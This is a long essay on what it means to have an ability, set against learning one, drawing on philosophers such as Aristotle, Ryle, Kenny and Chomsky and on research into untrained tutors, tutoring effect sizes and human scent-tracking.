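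A success can surprise the person who achieves it without being a fluke. Kirley (2022) distinguishes surprising success from fluky success, which is too lucky to be intentional. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, says of a pole vaulter that clearing the bar intentionally is a good indicator of ability.

Anyone who infers tomorrow's success from today's also assumes that conditions will be similar enough. *Nihil Obstat* (2025) suggests that people judge abilities with a "persistence heuristic", a rule of thumb that small changes do not matter. The rule works well for a lesson, which would probably have gone just as well at a different table, but badly for Susie's bull, because a slightly different movement of her wrist would have sent the dart into the wall.

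### Competence and performance

A failure can make an ability seem absent when it is present. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, their actual use of it in concrete situations. Fluent speakers lose their thread, get distracted and make slips. A linguist who treated every slip as evidence of what the speaker knows would describe the language wrongly.

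Most people who hear "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" can't follow it, even though it only repeats the construction in "The mouse the cat caught escaped", which they follow easily. With a pencil and a minute to think, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse escaped. They don't have to learn any more English to do this, so the obstacle was probably how much they could hold in memory. Chomsky later insisted that knowing a language is different from being able to use it. Psychologists have borrowed his distinction more loosely, to contrast what someone is able to do with what they do on a particular day, as when a nurse who can add gets a sum wrong at the end of a night shift.

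The way a tester poses a task can also hide an ability. In a test that Jean Piaget made famous, an adult shows a young child two equal rows of counters, spreads one row out and asks again whether the rows have the same number. Many children say the longer row has more. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a "naughty teddy" disturb the row, apparently by accident, and far more children answered correctly. One explanation is that when an adult deliberately moves the counters and repeats the question, children assume the answer must have changed.

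### Excuses

Ryle was right that someone who knows French won't always understand it, but a man who knows no French could make excuses too. He could say that he was tired on Monday, that the visitor mumbled on Tuesday, and that Wednesday's newspaper article was about bond markets. Any of these might be true. But if we accept a new excuse after every failure, nothing he does can count against his claim to know French, and we can no longer use it to predict what will happen when someone speaks French to him.

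Theories of ability do little to prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account that David Lewis left unpublished at his death. Roughly, someone can do a thing if some basic action of theirs would amount to doing it and nothing obstructs that action. The account needs a theory of obstacles, which Lewis only began. Some philosophers apply the idea of a mask very widely. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, argues that neuroscientists who manipulate someone's brain mask that person's rational abilities. If abilities can survive even such interference, it is hard to rule out a masked ability behind almost any failure.

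A better safeguard is to make the excuse testable. Before the next test, the man should name the obstacle precisely enough that someone else could check whether it is present. We then remove it and test him again. If he blames tiredness and technical vocabulary, he can sleep well and read an article that he has agreed is ordinary. If he understands it, he was probably right about the earlier failures. If he doesn't, he can't use that excuse again, and he should have to do more to persuade us of the next one.

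Repeating a test makes a lucky pass more likely. Someone with a one-in-five chance of passing by guesswork has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. We therefore need to know about all the attempts, and the same is true when testers report an AI model's best result out of many tries.

Removing an obstacle can also make a task easier for people who lack the ability. In 1986 Chris Moore and Douglas Frye repeated the teddy experiment, but in some trials a counter was really added or taken away. Children did worse on those trials when the teddy made the change than when the adult did. Perhaps the teddy distracted them, and they answered "the same" whatever had happened. If so, some of the correct answers in 1974 did not show understanding. A good retest should therefore include questions with a different correct answer, or people known to lack the ability.

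### Evidence about someone who has never tried

The accountant has no successes or failures at tutoring to weigh. But people often know, without trying, that they can't do something. In the seminar handout *Ability and epistemology*, Mandelkern (2024) gives the example of running a four-minute mile, which he knows he can't do. Someone whose fastest mile took nine minutes doesn't need to attempt a four-minute one to find out. If indirect evidence can establish that someone lacks an ability, it would be strange if it could never establish that someone has one.

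It is harder to establish that someone has an ability than that she lacks it. A runner who lacks speed can't run the mile in four minutes whatever her other strengths are, but a person who has every component skill of tutoring may still be unable to combine them. So it would help to know how the accountant manages when she has to use several of those skills at once. We could show her a child's claim that a third plus a quarter is two sevenths, and ask what the child was probably thinking and how she would reply. We could also find out whether she changes her explanation when a client is lost, or only repeats it more slowly. And if other adults with similar skills usually did well the first time they tutored, that would be a reason to expect the same of her.

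The most direct evidence would be a first session with an ordinary twelve-year-old, held after we had agreed what would count as a good result and which excuses we would accept (perhaps a fever, but not boredom). If nobody had coached her and the session went well from the first few minutes, the best explanation would be that she could already tutor the child when it began. If it started badly and improved, she might have learned how during the hour.

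## Where does having an ability end and being able to learn it begin?

Most people learn a little when they first do something, as the cyclist did from his leaflet. If any learning at all showed that they had lacked the ability when they started, hardly anyone would have had an ability before using it. So we need to know how much learning, or which kind, shows that someone lacked the ability.

### Two ways of being a potential knower

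In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which we can call a man a knower. In the first, he is a knower only because he is human and humans can have knowledge. In the second, he has learned grammar but isn't thinking about it. In the third, he is now using that knowledge, for example to recognise a particular letter A.

The first two men are both potential knowers, but they become actual knowers in different ways. The man who has never studied grammar needs instruction, which changes him. The man who has studied it can use his knowledge whenever he wishes, unless something outside him gets in the way. Aristotle thought it absurd to say that a builder is "altered" when he uses his skill to build a house.

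Aristotle adds that a boy and an adult may both become generals, but in different senses, and that the two stages have no separate names. Martha Nussbaum has named similar stages in her political philosophy, but ordinary English still has no names for them, which is partly why people misunderstand each other when they say that someone "could" tutor. Aristotle doesn't say what his adult has done so far. An officer who has studied war for twenty years but never commanded an army may be at the second stage without ever having exercised the ability.

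Aristotle's phrase "at will" brings his second stage close to the conditional analysis, and both leave open how much may happen between wishing to do something and doing it. The officer, for example, would presumably want a map and a day with his staff before giving any orders.

Anthony Kenny, who invented the hopeless darts player, uses a similar distinction to define the mind. In *The Origin of the Soul*, he defines it as the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities, which makes it "a capacity for capacities". Knowing English is an ability, which people exercise by speaking, reading and understanding it. A baby doesn't know English, but it has a mind because it has the capacity to acquire abilities like that one.

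A newborn baby has the capacity to learn English but doesn't yet know any. In *To Mind via Syntax*, Kenny reports Chomsky's argument that we can't credit a child with knowing English from birth, because it could learn Japanese just as well. Adults can also be able to learn a language they don't know. David Lewis joked that he can speak Finnish, unlike an ape, but that nobody should take him to Helsinki as their interpreter.

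Learning to do something doesn't always involve doing it. Kenny (2013) points out in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain* that someone can know the hymn "Adeste Fideles" for years without ever singing it. They might have learned it by listening to others. Aristotle's harpists learn by playing the harp, but the hymn example suggests that people can acquire at least some abilities long before they first use them.

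### Four tutors

Suppose that a neighbour asks four adults to help the same twelve-year-old with fractions.

- The accountant starts at once, and the hour goes well.
- Owen knows fractions as well as she does, but he would take the pencil and do the sums himself while the child watched. After a ten-minute briefing from a teacher, he would give a good lesson.
- Hilda explains things well, but she has forgotten how to add fractions with different denominators. She would need about six hours with a textbook.
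- Marek teaches fractions to children in Poland. This child speaks only English, and he speaks none, so he would need perhaps 600 hours of lessons first.

Most people would agree that the accountant can tutor this child now and that Marek can't. The cases of Owen and Hilda are much less clear.

Needing new information before they can succeed doesn't always mean that a person lacks an ability. If it did, the line would fall just after the accountant. But a teacher with thirty years' experience also has to find out which exercises the child is stuck on, just as a taxi driver has to ask for the address, and neither of them is learning how to do the job. People can also lack an ability when information isn't what they're missing. A beginner on the violin may remember everything her teacher has told her about bowing and still sound dreadful. She can't play, and more information wouldn't help her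 much.

We could count only information about how to do the task, and ignore information about the particular case. This is an improvement because it separates the teacher's advice about the pencil from a page number. But whether information belongs to the method or the case depends on which ability we are asking about. Maisy knew how to dial a combination and lacked only the ten digits for one particular safe, yet she couldn't open it.

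Time and practice are easier to measure, but the time someone needs doesn't reliably show whether she is acquiring an ability or already has it. René Descartes wrote in a letter of 1629, which Kenny quotes, that a person can learn in a day to name all of the infinitely many numbers in a new language. At breakfast she can't name 1,938,209 in that language, and by supper she can, though she may never have heard anyone say it. She acquired that ability during the day. A barrister, by contrast, may need three weeks with the papers before she can argue a case, but nobody would say she is spending those weeks learning to be a barrister.

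Any time limit would also be arbitrary, and it would measure how fast people learn rather than what they can already do. Suppose two people both drop the balls whenever they try to juggle, but one would learn in ten minutes and the other in two hours. If we set the limit at fifteen minutes, we would say that the first can already juggle and the second can't, although neither can keep three balls in the air.

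Whether a person could find the method unaided doesn't seem to settle whether they have the ability. By that test, the cyclist couldn't mend his tyre, because he needed the leaflet. But many good cooks follow recipes, and it would be odd to say that they can't make the dishes. Finding a method unaided can also be a way of learning it. According to his sister, the young Blaise Pascal learned a good deal of geometry by working it out without a book.

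The account in *Agentive Modals* also has trouble separating having an ability from being able to learn it. On this account, what matters is whether the person could reasonably decide on some available action as a way of reaching the goal. Hilda knows that she could study a textbook and then sit down with the child. Unless we limit how long an action can be, she counts as able to tutor, and the same reasoning applies to Marek, who knows that language courses exist. We could add a deadline and accurately say that Hilda can tutor by Saturday but not tonight, but this would be equally true of someone who was going to learn everything on Friday.

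The last suggestion is that a change in someone's circumstances gives them an opportunity, whereas a change in the person gives them an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related distinction that Kadri Vihvelin draws between narrow and wide abilities. Narrow abilities depend only on a person's internal constitution, so two people who are exactly alike inside have the same ones. Wide abilities also depend on the person's surroundings. Handing a tennis player a racquet changes only her surroundings, but briefing Owen changes what is in his head.

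This works for the racquet, but waking a sleeping tennis player changes her without teaching her anything. A more serious problem is that we can often fill the same gap by changing either the person or the circumstances. If the teacher left her advice on a card on the table, Owen could glance at it and give a good lesson. If the neighbour hired an interpreter, Marek could start tonight. And if lacking an interpreter is like lacking a racquet, then Marek can already tutor the child, and everyone who can give a speech can give one to a Finnish-speaking audience.

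I think a better test than any of these lines is whether someone who undoubtedly has the ability would need the same help. An experienced tutor would need the page number, so needing it doesn't count against Owen. She wouldn't need anyone to tell her to leave the pencil with the child, so if Owen does, he has something to learn, though not much. She wouldn't need Marek's interpreter either, so he lacks the ability to tutor English-speaking children, though he can tutor Polish-speaking ones as well as anybody.

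The comparison has limits. Good tutors differ in what they need, and a task that nobody has ever done has no expert to compare with. It is also unclear how to treat an expert who has been away from the work for ten years and needs reminding of things she used to know.

### Learning it again

Hilda has gone much longer than that without using fractions. Whether she still has any of her old ability depends partly on how recovering an ability differs from acquiring it again. Chomsky and Kenny argued about a case of this kind, and Tsohatzidis (2020) describes their exchange in *Grammars as objects of knowledge*.

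Chomsky imagined an English speaker with a brain injury that leaves her language centres intact but stops her from using English, even in thought. When the effects recede, she can use English again without having heard any more of it. Chomsky held that she knew English throughout but had no ability to use it while the effects lasted, and he concluded that knowing a language can't be an ability.

Kenny replied that we can just as naturally say that she kept the ability but couldn't exercise it. His reason was that she would use it again "without any of the normal acquisition processes". Chomsky objected that Kenny had invented a new sense of "ability" to save the theory. Tsohatzidis agrees with Kenny, and applies Aristotle's argument about the builder to sleeping footballers and conductors. The argument seems right, but it doesn't show that ordinary usage supports Kenny in the injury case,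 since people do say that a stroke has taken away someone's speech.

Kenny's test is useful whichever word we prefer. It depends on how a person gets from failure to success, regardless of how long that takes. Someone whose English returns after a year of rest hasn't done anything like learning a language. Hilda, however, would have to read explanations and work through exercises, as she did at school, so by Kenny's test she has lost the ability and would be learning it again.

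But she would probably learn faster this time. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory in the 1880s, found that he could relearn lists of nonsense syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he no longer remembered them. So some trace of Hilda's schooling may well survive. If one worked example brought everything back, her case would look more like a recovery. Many cases fall between that and starting again from nothing, and Kenny said that the concept of a capacity to use English has fuzzy edges.

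Tsohatzidis adds the case of a baby whose injury prevents any use of language for ten years, after which the child dies. The child obviously never knew English, and Tsohatzidis takes this to be a problem for anyone who thinks we can describe knowledge of a language without mentioning behaviour. The case is weaker evidence that abilities require exercise, because the child also never learned a language, whereas the person who knows the hymn has learned it and only hasn't performed it.

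### Measuring the distance

If the cases shade into one another, we might give up looking for a line and say that people have abilities to different degrees. On this view, the cheaper it would be for someone to reach reliable success, the more fully they have the ability. Suppose that the neighbour wants good sessions at least 60% of the time, and that the four tutors compare like this:

| Tutor | Good sessions without preparation | Preparation | Good sessions afterwards |
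|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accountant | 70% | none | 70% |
| Owen | 40% | 10 minutes | 65% |
| Hilda | 10% | 6 hours | 65% |
| Marek | 0% | 600 hours | 75% |

Hilda's preparation takes 36 times as long as Owen's, and Marek's takes 100 times as long as Hilda's. The view doesn't require a cut-off anywhere between these times. It also explains why a parent who needs someone this evening and a charity recruiting for next year might give different answers about the same person. Testers could apply the view to an AI model by measuring how much fine-tuning, or further training, the model needs before it succeeds.

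Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* defends the idea of "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that she lacks it. Owen looks like an in-between case of ability. We could describe him completely, including what he would do with the pencil, and still have no good reason to insist that he has the ability or that he lacks it.

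One objection is that almost everyone could learn to tutor with enough time and effort, so almost everyone would have the ability to some degree. Marek would have a little ability to tutor in English, and a newborn would have a little ability to speak English and Japanese.

A defender can reply that everyone has some height and not everyone is tall. What it would take to acquire an ability gives us a scale, and whoever is asking decides how far along it a person must be to count as able. This allows the neighbour to refuse to say that Marek "can", but it doesn't show that the scale measures how much of the ability he has. Being able to acquire an ability easily isn't the same as having part of it. Someone who lives ten minutes from the station isn't partly at the station, and a fast learner who would be juggling in ten minutes can't already juggle slightly.

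The time a person needs to learn something can change without anything happening to the person. If somebody published a textbook that was twice as good, Hilda might need three hours instead of six. On this view, she would then have more of the ability to tutor, even if she had never heard of the book.

The table contains two measurements, and it would be better to keep them separate. The first column of figures shows how much of the ability each person has now, which comes in degrees, as Jaster's success view allows. The preparation time shows how far each person is from having enough of it. People with more of the ability now are often closer to having enough, but not always. A retired violinist with stiff fingers may play far better today than a gifted beginner and still be further from playing well enough for a concert. Somebody choosing a soloist for tonight needs to know how well each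 candidate plays now, while somebody awarding a scholarship may care more about how much preparation each one needs.

### Beliefs nobody has formed yet

Epistemologists face a similar boundary with beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry believes plaid ties are hideous, even though the thought rarely crosses his mind. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, and it resembles an ability that someone has but isn't using.

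In a 1994 paper, Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A person with a dispositional belief already holds it and only has to call it to mind, while a person with a disposition to believe doesn't yet hold the belief but would form it if the question came up. For example, an adult asked whether 7 times 8 is 56 will probably remember that it is. Asked whether 17 times 6 is 102, she may have to add 60 and 42 before she agrees. She says yes both times, but she believed only the first before she was asked.

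Some philosophers take a broader view and hold that people implicitly believe whatever they can swiftly derive from what they explicitly believe. Anyone who thinks there are eight planets would then also believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. As the encyclopedia points out, swiftness is a matter of degree, so this view has the same weakness as a time limit on learning to juggle. It gives no sharp boundary between what someone believes and what they could merely work out.

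At the other extreme is a view that Palermos calls epistemic presentism, on which people have no dispositional beliefs and believe something only while they are thinking of it. Part of its appeal is that it avoids "knowledge bloat", the worry that a theory will imply that people know far too much, which is much like the worry that every learner will count as having the ability. But it applies the Megarian view to beliefs and seems just as drastic, since it implies that Harry has no opinion about plaid ties while he is thinking about lunch.

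Audi's distinction helps with Owen's case. When the teacher tells him to leave the pencil with the child, he might say, "Of course, that's how I taught my son to cook," and the briefing would have reminded him of something he knew. Or the idea might be new to him, and he might accept it because the teacher says so. His lesson could be equally good either way, but only in the second case would he have learned something about tutoring.

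The parallel is limited because exercising an ability often involves forming new beliefs. The adult who worked out 17 times 6 formed a new belief, but she could already multiply. Similarly, the accountant may think of a new way to explain thirds, and notice halfway through the hour that the child understands cakes better than number lines. Forming these beliefs during the lesson doesn't show that she couldn't tutor when she sat down. To have the ability at that point, she needed a way of dealing with cases she hadn't met, and Audi's distinction wasn't designed to identify that.

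### Knowing how without being able

In the examples so far, the person who can't do something lacks some knowledge or practice, but a retired ski instructor may lack neither. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, she is no longer physically able to ski down the slopes, but she still seems to know how to ski and can teach it to others.

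Ryle is most closely associated with the view that knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. Stanley and Williamson hold instead that knowing how to ski is knowing, of some way of skiing, that it is a way for you to ski. If they are right, a ski instructor can keep this knowledge after her knees become too weak for her to ski. People who think know-how requires ability usually reply that she still has the ability in a broad sense, because she would ski successfully in some relevant circumstances, perhaps with healthier knees. Boylan proposes that claims about knowing how have two readings, and that only one implies ability.

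The reply lets us say that the instructor can ski, but anyone who gives it has to explain why circumstances in which she has better knees are relevant and circumstances in which Hilda has reread her textbook are not. A reasonable answer is that surgery would let the instructor ski again without teaching her anything. But that answer relies on the difference between knowing and not knowing, which is a reason to ask about know-how and ability separately. The instructor can't ski, but she knows how, so she doesn't need lessons and might give very good ones.

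Owen's case depends on how much know-how contributes to skill. Carlotta Pavese and Bob Beddor argue that a skill is a state of knowing certain facts. If so, a briefing could in principle supply everything Owen was missing. Other philosophers, including Ellen Fridland, think skills have to develop through practice. Fridland emphasises the control that lets a skilled person adjust what she is doing as things change. After the briefing, Owen might be able to explain why the child should hold the pencil, but still take it from her as soon as she hesitates. In that case, ten minutes would have been enough to teach him how to tutor, but he would need some practice before he could do it.

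## Can people who have never taught tutor?

Owen and his ten-minute briefing are invented, but schools often have people with no teaching experience tutor pupils after a little preparation. Researchers have measured how much these pupils learn, usually by comparing them with similar pupils who have no tutor.

They report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If untutored pupils average 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and tutored pupils average 64, the effect size is 0.4. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, explain that an effect of 1 would take a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 84th. An effect of 0.4 would take the same pupil to about the 66th. The two groups would still overlap a great deal. If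 we picked one pupil at random from each group, the tutored one would score higher about 61% of the time.

An effect size can show whether pupils tend to learn more with tutors of a certain kind than without them. It doesn't show how often a tutor's sessions go well, which is what matters on Jaster's success view. An average gain of four points could mean that every pupil gained four, or that half gained eight and the rest gained nothing.

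### Children as tutors

Some of the least experienced tutors are schoolchildren. A 1982 meta-analysis by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik combined the results of 65 evaluations of programmes in which pupils tutored other pupils. According to Education Northwest, an American research organisation, 52 of these evaluations reported test scores. The average effect size for the tutored pupils was 0.40. Their tutors learned too, with an average effect size of 0.33, and the more structured programmes tended to do better.

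More recent trials have had similar results. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 265 randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets a tutor. The average effect was 0.36 for pupils tutored by other pupils. After allowing for other differences between programmes, the paper found no clear advantage for teachers over pupil tutors. However, SUMMA (2019), an education research body in Latin America, warns that recent individual studies of peer tutoring have not reproduced the effects found in meta-analyses.

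If a ten-year-old can help a classmate learn to read, most literate adults probably can too. But the ten-year-old usually has a routine to follow and a teacher in the room, so whoever designed the routine deserves part of the credit.

### Teachers, volunteers and parents

*The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) combined 96 randomized trials of tutoring by adults and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. It also compared kinds of tutor, including "paraprofessionals", who tutor as part of their work but are not certified teachers, such as school assistants, education students and recent graduates on service fellowships.

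| Tutors | Trials | Effect size | A pupil at the 50th percentile would rise to about |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teachers | 18 | 0.50 | 69th |
| Paraprofessionals | 46 | 0.40 | 66th |
| Volunteers | 24 | 0.21 | 58th |
| Parents | 11 | 0.23 | 59th |

(A few trials included more than one kind of tutor.)

The programmes differed in more than who did the tutoring, so the results don't show that volunteers have a bit less than half of a teacher's ability. Many of the largest effects for teachers came from Reading Recovery, which gives daily lessons to six-year-olds who are struggling to read, and young children tend to gain more from reading tutoring than older ones. When Nickow and colleagues allowed for such differences, teachers still had larger effects, but most of the gap was no longer statistically reliable.

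How often volunteers tutor may matter a great deal. Their average effect was 0.14 in thirteen trials where they tutored once or twice a week, and 0.60 in six trials where they tutored four or five days a week. Nobody assigned volunteers to these schedules at random, and the more frequent programmes may have been better in other ways. Even so, volunteers who look weak on average might have been able to teach the children more if they had seen them more often.

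The amount of preparation also varied. Volunteers for the American programme Reading Partners received about an hour of training, while older adults in another programme, Experience Corps, received 15 to 32 hours. Both programmes had effects of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 in large trials. Time to Read, in Northern Ireland, sent people from local businesses into schools for half an hour a week with little guidance, and had no significant effect. A later version with two sessions a week and more training had a modest effect, but it is impossible to say which change caused it.

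The best results for people who weren't teachers came from programmes that gave them more help. Number Rockets, a maths programme for six-year-olds, gives tutors about 45 scripted lessons. In an early trial with graduate students as tutors, the effect was about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was almost the same in a trial of nearly a thousand children in four districts, where the tutors came from the local community. In Chicago, recent graduates without teaching certificates tutored teenage boys in maths, two at a time, for 55 minutes every school day. A trial with over 2,700 boys found effects of 0.19 to 0.31 standard deviations on maths tests, which is large for that age group.

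Some of the averages are probably too high. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024) found an average effect of 0.288 instead of 0.37 in *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, an updated analysis of 89 trials. According to EdCentral, a British education site, this version counted only tests that neither the researchers nor the programme's developers had written. A test written for a programme is more likely to cover exactly what its tutors taught.

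We also learn little from the trials about the accountant's case. Almost all the volunteers were helping with reading, and only two of the volunteer studies in the 2020 analysis involved maths. Three studies included pupils of about eleven or older, and their average effect was 0.12. Nearly any adult can read a six-year-old's book, but many would have trouble adding fractions with different denominators, so volunteers' success in teaching reading is weak evidence about whether they could teach maths.

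### Why larger programmes do worse

Kraft and colleagues found that the average effect fell steadily as programmes grew:

| Pupils offered tutoring | Effect size |
|---|---:|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 |

In American programmes, on tests that researchers hadn't written, the effects for the two largest groups were only 0.21 and 0.16. An obvious explanation for the decline is that good tutors are scarce and large programmes run out of them. If so, it would be evidence that most people can't tutor well.

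But larger programmes in these trials were slightly more likely than small ones to use teachers and paraprofessionals. They differed more clearly in the tutoring pupils received. Programmes with 1,000 pupils or more provided 27 hours on average, compared with 39 hours in programmes with 100 to 399, and were less likely to offer one-to-one tutoring. Differences in design accounted for about 30% of the decline. Larger programmes may also have reached pupils who needed the help less.

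Part of the decline may not be real, because small programmes often select pupils with similar scores, which reduces the standard deviation. A gain of four points is an effect size of 0.4 if the standard deviation is 10, but 0.5 if it is 8.

Nashville's schools hired their own teachers as tutors and eventually reached more than 4,000 pupils. Kraft and colleagues report an effect of only 0.09 in reading and none in maths, which does not show that the teachers were unable to teach. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a trial from 2023–24 in which 9,000 pupils had tutors and 11,000 did not. Tutoring added only one or two months' worth of learning. Each minute seemed as effective as in earlier research, but pupils received too few. A tutor whose pupil is in another lesson cannot use her ability, like a tennis player without a racquet, so the small effect is a poor measure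 of it.

### What untrained tutors do in a session

Researchers have recorded tutoring sessions and analysed the transcripts to learn what the tutor contributed, which test scores don't show. In 1994 Arthur Graesser and Natalie Person described recordings of graduate students tutoring undergraduates in research methods and of high-school students tutoring twelve- and thirteen-year-olds in algebra. The tutors knew the material but had no training in tutoring. Each pupil asked about 240 times as many questions per hour as a typical pupil asks in a classroom.

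Graesser, Person and Joseph Magliano found a common pattern in these sessions. The tutor asked a question, the pupil answered, and the tutor said briefly whether the answer was right. The two then improved the answer together, with the tutor offering hints and examples or finishing the pupil's sentences. Finally, the tutor checked whether the pupil had understood. In a classroom, the exchange usually ends once the teacher has judged the answer, but these untrained tutors kept working on it with their pupils without anyone telling them to.

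These tutors seldom used other techniques, such as asking a series of questions to lead a pupil to notice her own mistake, or deliberately reducing their help as she improved. They often asked "Do you understand?", but they learned little from the reply, because the pupils who knew more were often the ones who admitted they were confused. The accountant has had clients who only pretended to follow, and that experience would help her here if she remembered it in time.

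Experienced teachers don't necessarily do all of this either. In 1987 Ralph Putnam watched several of them tutor children in addition. The teachers rarely tried to work out why a child had made a mistake, and mostly followed a planned sequence of topics, adjusting it as they went. By contrast, Mark Lepper and his colleagues studied tutors they had picked for their unusual success. Those tutors taught mainly through questions and hints, and seldom told a child outright that an answer was wrong.

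### How much of the work the pupil does

Expert tutoring has a high reputation, partly because of a 1984 article by Benjamin Bloom. He reported that one-to-one teaching could raise pupils' scores by about two standard deviations, enough to take an average pupil to the 98th percentile. He relied on small experiments by two of his doctoral students, and no later meta-analysis described here has found an average effect even half as large.

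Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review compared human tutors with computer programs that predate today's language models. He defined a human tutor as an adult who knows the subject well and works with one student at a time, with no training in tutoring required. The human tutors' average effect, compared with no tutoring, was 0.79, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. VanLehn (2012) gives an average of 0.76 for programs that respond to each step of a student's work and 0.31 for programs that respond only to the final answer. In a 2011 talk on the same research, *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, VanLehn argued that more detailed interaction helps up to a point and then adds little.

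The human figure came from only ten comparisons, too few to conclude that people and programs are exactly equal, and they may succeed in different ways. But if software that checks each step and offers a hint does about as well as a person, much of what a person contributes may be equally simple. An adult who knows fractions can watch a child's working and tell the child to look at a line again.

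Michelene Chi and her colleagues examined the tutor's role more directly in 2001. Eleven tutors, most of them nursing students, each taught one thirteen- or fourteen-year-old about blood circulation, using a written text. Left to themselves, the tutors talked a great deal and mostly explained. In a second experiment, Chi's team told tutors not to explain anything or say whether an answer was right, but to use general prompts, such as asking what a passage meant or what the pupil was thinking. The pupils learned about as much as in the first experiment.

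The tutors' explanations, which took up much of the first experiment, were apparently not essential. When the tutors stopped explaining, the pupils read more of the text and did more of the reasoning themselves. The experiments had so few pupils that they could easily have missed a moderate difference between tutoring with and without explanations. In a larger physics study in 2008, Chi, Marguerite Roy and Robert Hausmann showed students recordings of other people's tutoring sessions. Students who watched in pairs and discussed the problems as they solved them learned about as much as students the tutor taught in person.

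None of these experiments measured what percentage of the gain comes from the pupil's own effort, but they suggest that it is large. Someone whose pupils do most of the work could still reasonably count as able to tutor, since getting a child to think about fractions for an hour is most of what a parent is paying for. But this makes the comparison group important. Most trials compare tutored pupils with pupils who carried on as usual. If the tutored pupils also spent more time on the subject, some of their gain may come from the extra time, and they might have made part of it by working through a worksheet alone.

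The second experiment is another example of the gap between competence and performance. It shows that untrained tutors may be able to use techniques they don't normally use. Tutors in the first experiment seldom relied on prompts alone, but instructions and a set of prompts were enough to get tutors in the second to do so.

Instructions may not be enough for every technique. Telling a tutor to diagnose misconceptions, for example, wouldn't help much if she can't recognise them. In 2004 Chi, Stephanie Siler and Heisawn Jeong found that tutors could usually tell which correct ideas a pupil was missing, but were poor at recognising what the pupil believed instead. A child might think that blood travels from the heart to the body and straight back, without a separate trip to the lungs. A tutor who notices only that the lungs are missing may add a fact about them without correcting the child's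 belief in a single loop.

Novice tutors seem to benefit from help responding to pupils' mistakes. NSSA's *Five Years of Tutoring Research*, a review from the National Student Support Accelerator at Stanford University, describes a study in which an AI tool gave human tutors live suggestions when a pupil went wrong. The pupils learned more, especially those with novice or less effective tutors. Like the card on Owen's table, the suggestions gave those tutors something they had been missing.

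### What most adults could do

Untrained tutors rarely do what the best tutors do, and they have trouble working out what a pupil is thinking, so the evidence here does not support the claim that most adults already have an expert tutor's skill. But that skill may raise a pupil's test score less than its reputation suggests, so someone without it can still be a useful tutor.

There is much better evidence that most adults can tutor with a script or short training. Programmes have succeeded with retired people, recent graduates, school assistants and children as tutors. Relying on a lesson plan doesn't show that these people lack the ability, since Reading Recovery's certified teachers also follow a fixed lesson structure after a year-long course and continue to receive advice. But NSSA notes that less experienced tutors typically need more training and feedback than others, and some of that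 help teaches them how to tutor.

The trials don't establish that most adults can help a pupil learn without any preparation, because few of them tested this. Of the programmes that Kraft and colleagues examined, 89% gave tutors a curriculum, and many also trained and supervised them. The tutors had usually volunteered or applied for the work, and programmes could turn away anyone who seemed unsuitable, so the trials probably included few adults who dislike children or can't do the maths. The claim is still plausible, since untrained tutors ask pupils questions and work on answers with them without being told to.

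A direct test would be to choose adults at random, give each of them a pupil, a topic and an hour but no materials, and compare the results with those of pupils who spent the hour working alone. Some of the adults would surely do harm, perhaps by confidently teaching a wrong method. The accountant should do better than average, because she knows fractions and explains things for a living. Judging from the transcripts, her main difficulty would be seeing why the child thinks that a third plus a quarter is two sevenths.

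## How much can people do that they ordinarily do not?

The untrained tutors in Michelene Chi's second experiment taught with prompts alone when asked to, which tutors seldom did without being asked. Psychologists and physiologists have found similar gaps between what people usually do and what they do on request, in tasks as different as following a smell and squeezing a handle. Someone who does better after a request may have had the ability all along or may have learned something in the meantime. To tell which, we need to know what changed between the worse performance and the better one.

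### Following a trail by smell

Few people have tried to follow a scent along the ground on their hands and knees, and most would probably guess that they can't. For *Mechanisms of scent-tracking in humans* (2007), Porter, Craven and colleagues laid a ten-metre trail of chocolate scent across a lawn in Berkeley, California. Thirty-two students tried to follow it by smell alone, wearing blindfolds, earmuffs, thick gloves, and knee and elbow pads to block their other senses. Two-thirds of them succeeded (CBS News). Nobody succeeded with a plugged nose, so luck can't explain the result (Vindy Archives, *Study: Humans have odor-tracking ability*).

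The participants were psychology students, not trained trackers. Those who succeeded could presumably follow a trail before the experiment, even if they would have denied it. But they first watched a video of the correct technique, which involves putting one's nose on the ground, something Porter remarked that people don't really want to do. If a student would have failed without the video, she had something small to learn, like Owen with his pencil. To find out how many students were in that position, the researchers would have needed another group that skipped the video.

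Each student also had three attempts. If everyone had a 30% chance of finishing on each attempt, about two-thirds would finish at least once. A 30% success rate would be poor for anyone who needed a reliable tracker. Alternatively, some students may have been able to finish nearly every time and others not at all.

A person's nostrils draw in air from separate regions about 3.5 centimetres apart, and comparing the two seems to help with steering. In the experiment, only 36% of 14 people succeeded with one nostril taped shut. The Psychologist reports that people also did worse when a device supplied both nostrils with the same air. The groups were small, but this separation is a lasting physical feature that the successful students already had, and it could explain an ability nobody had used.

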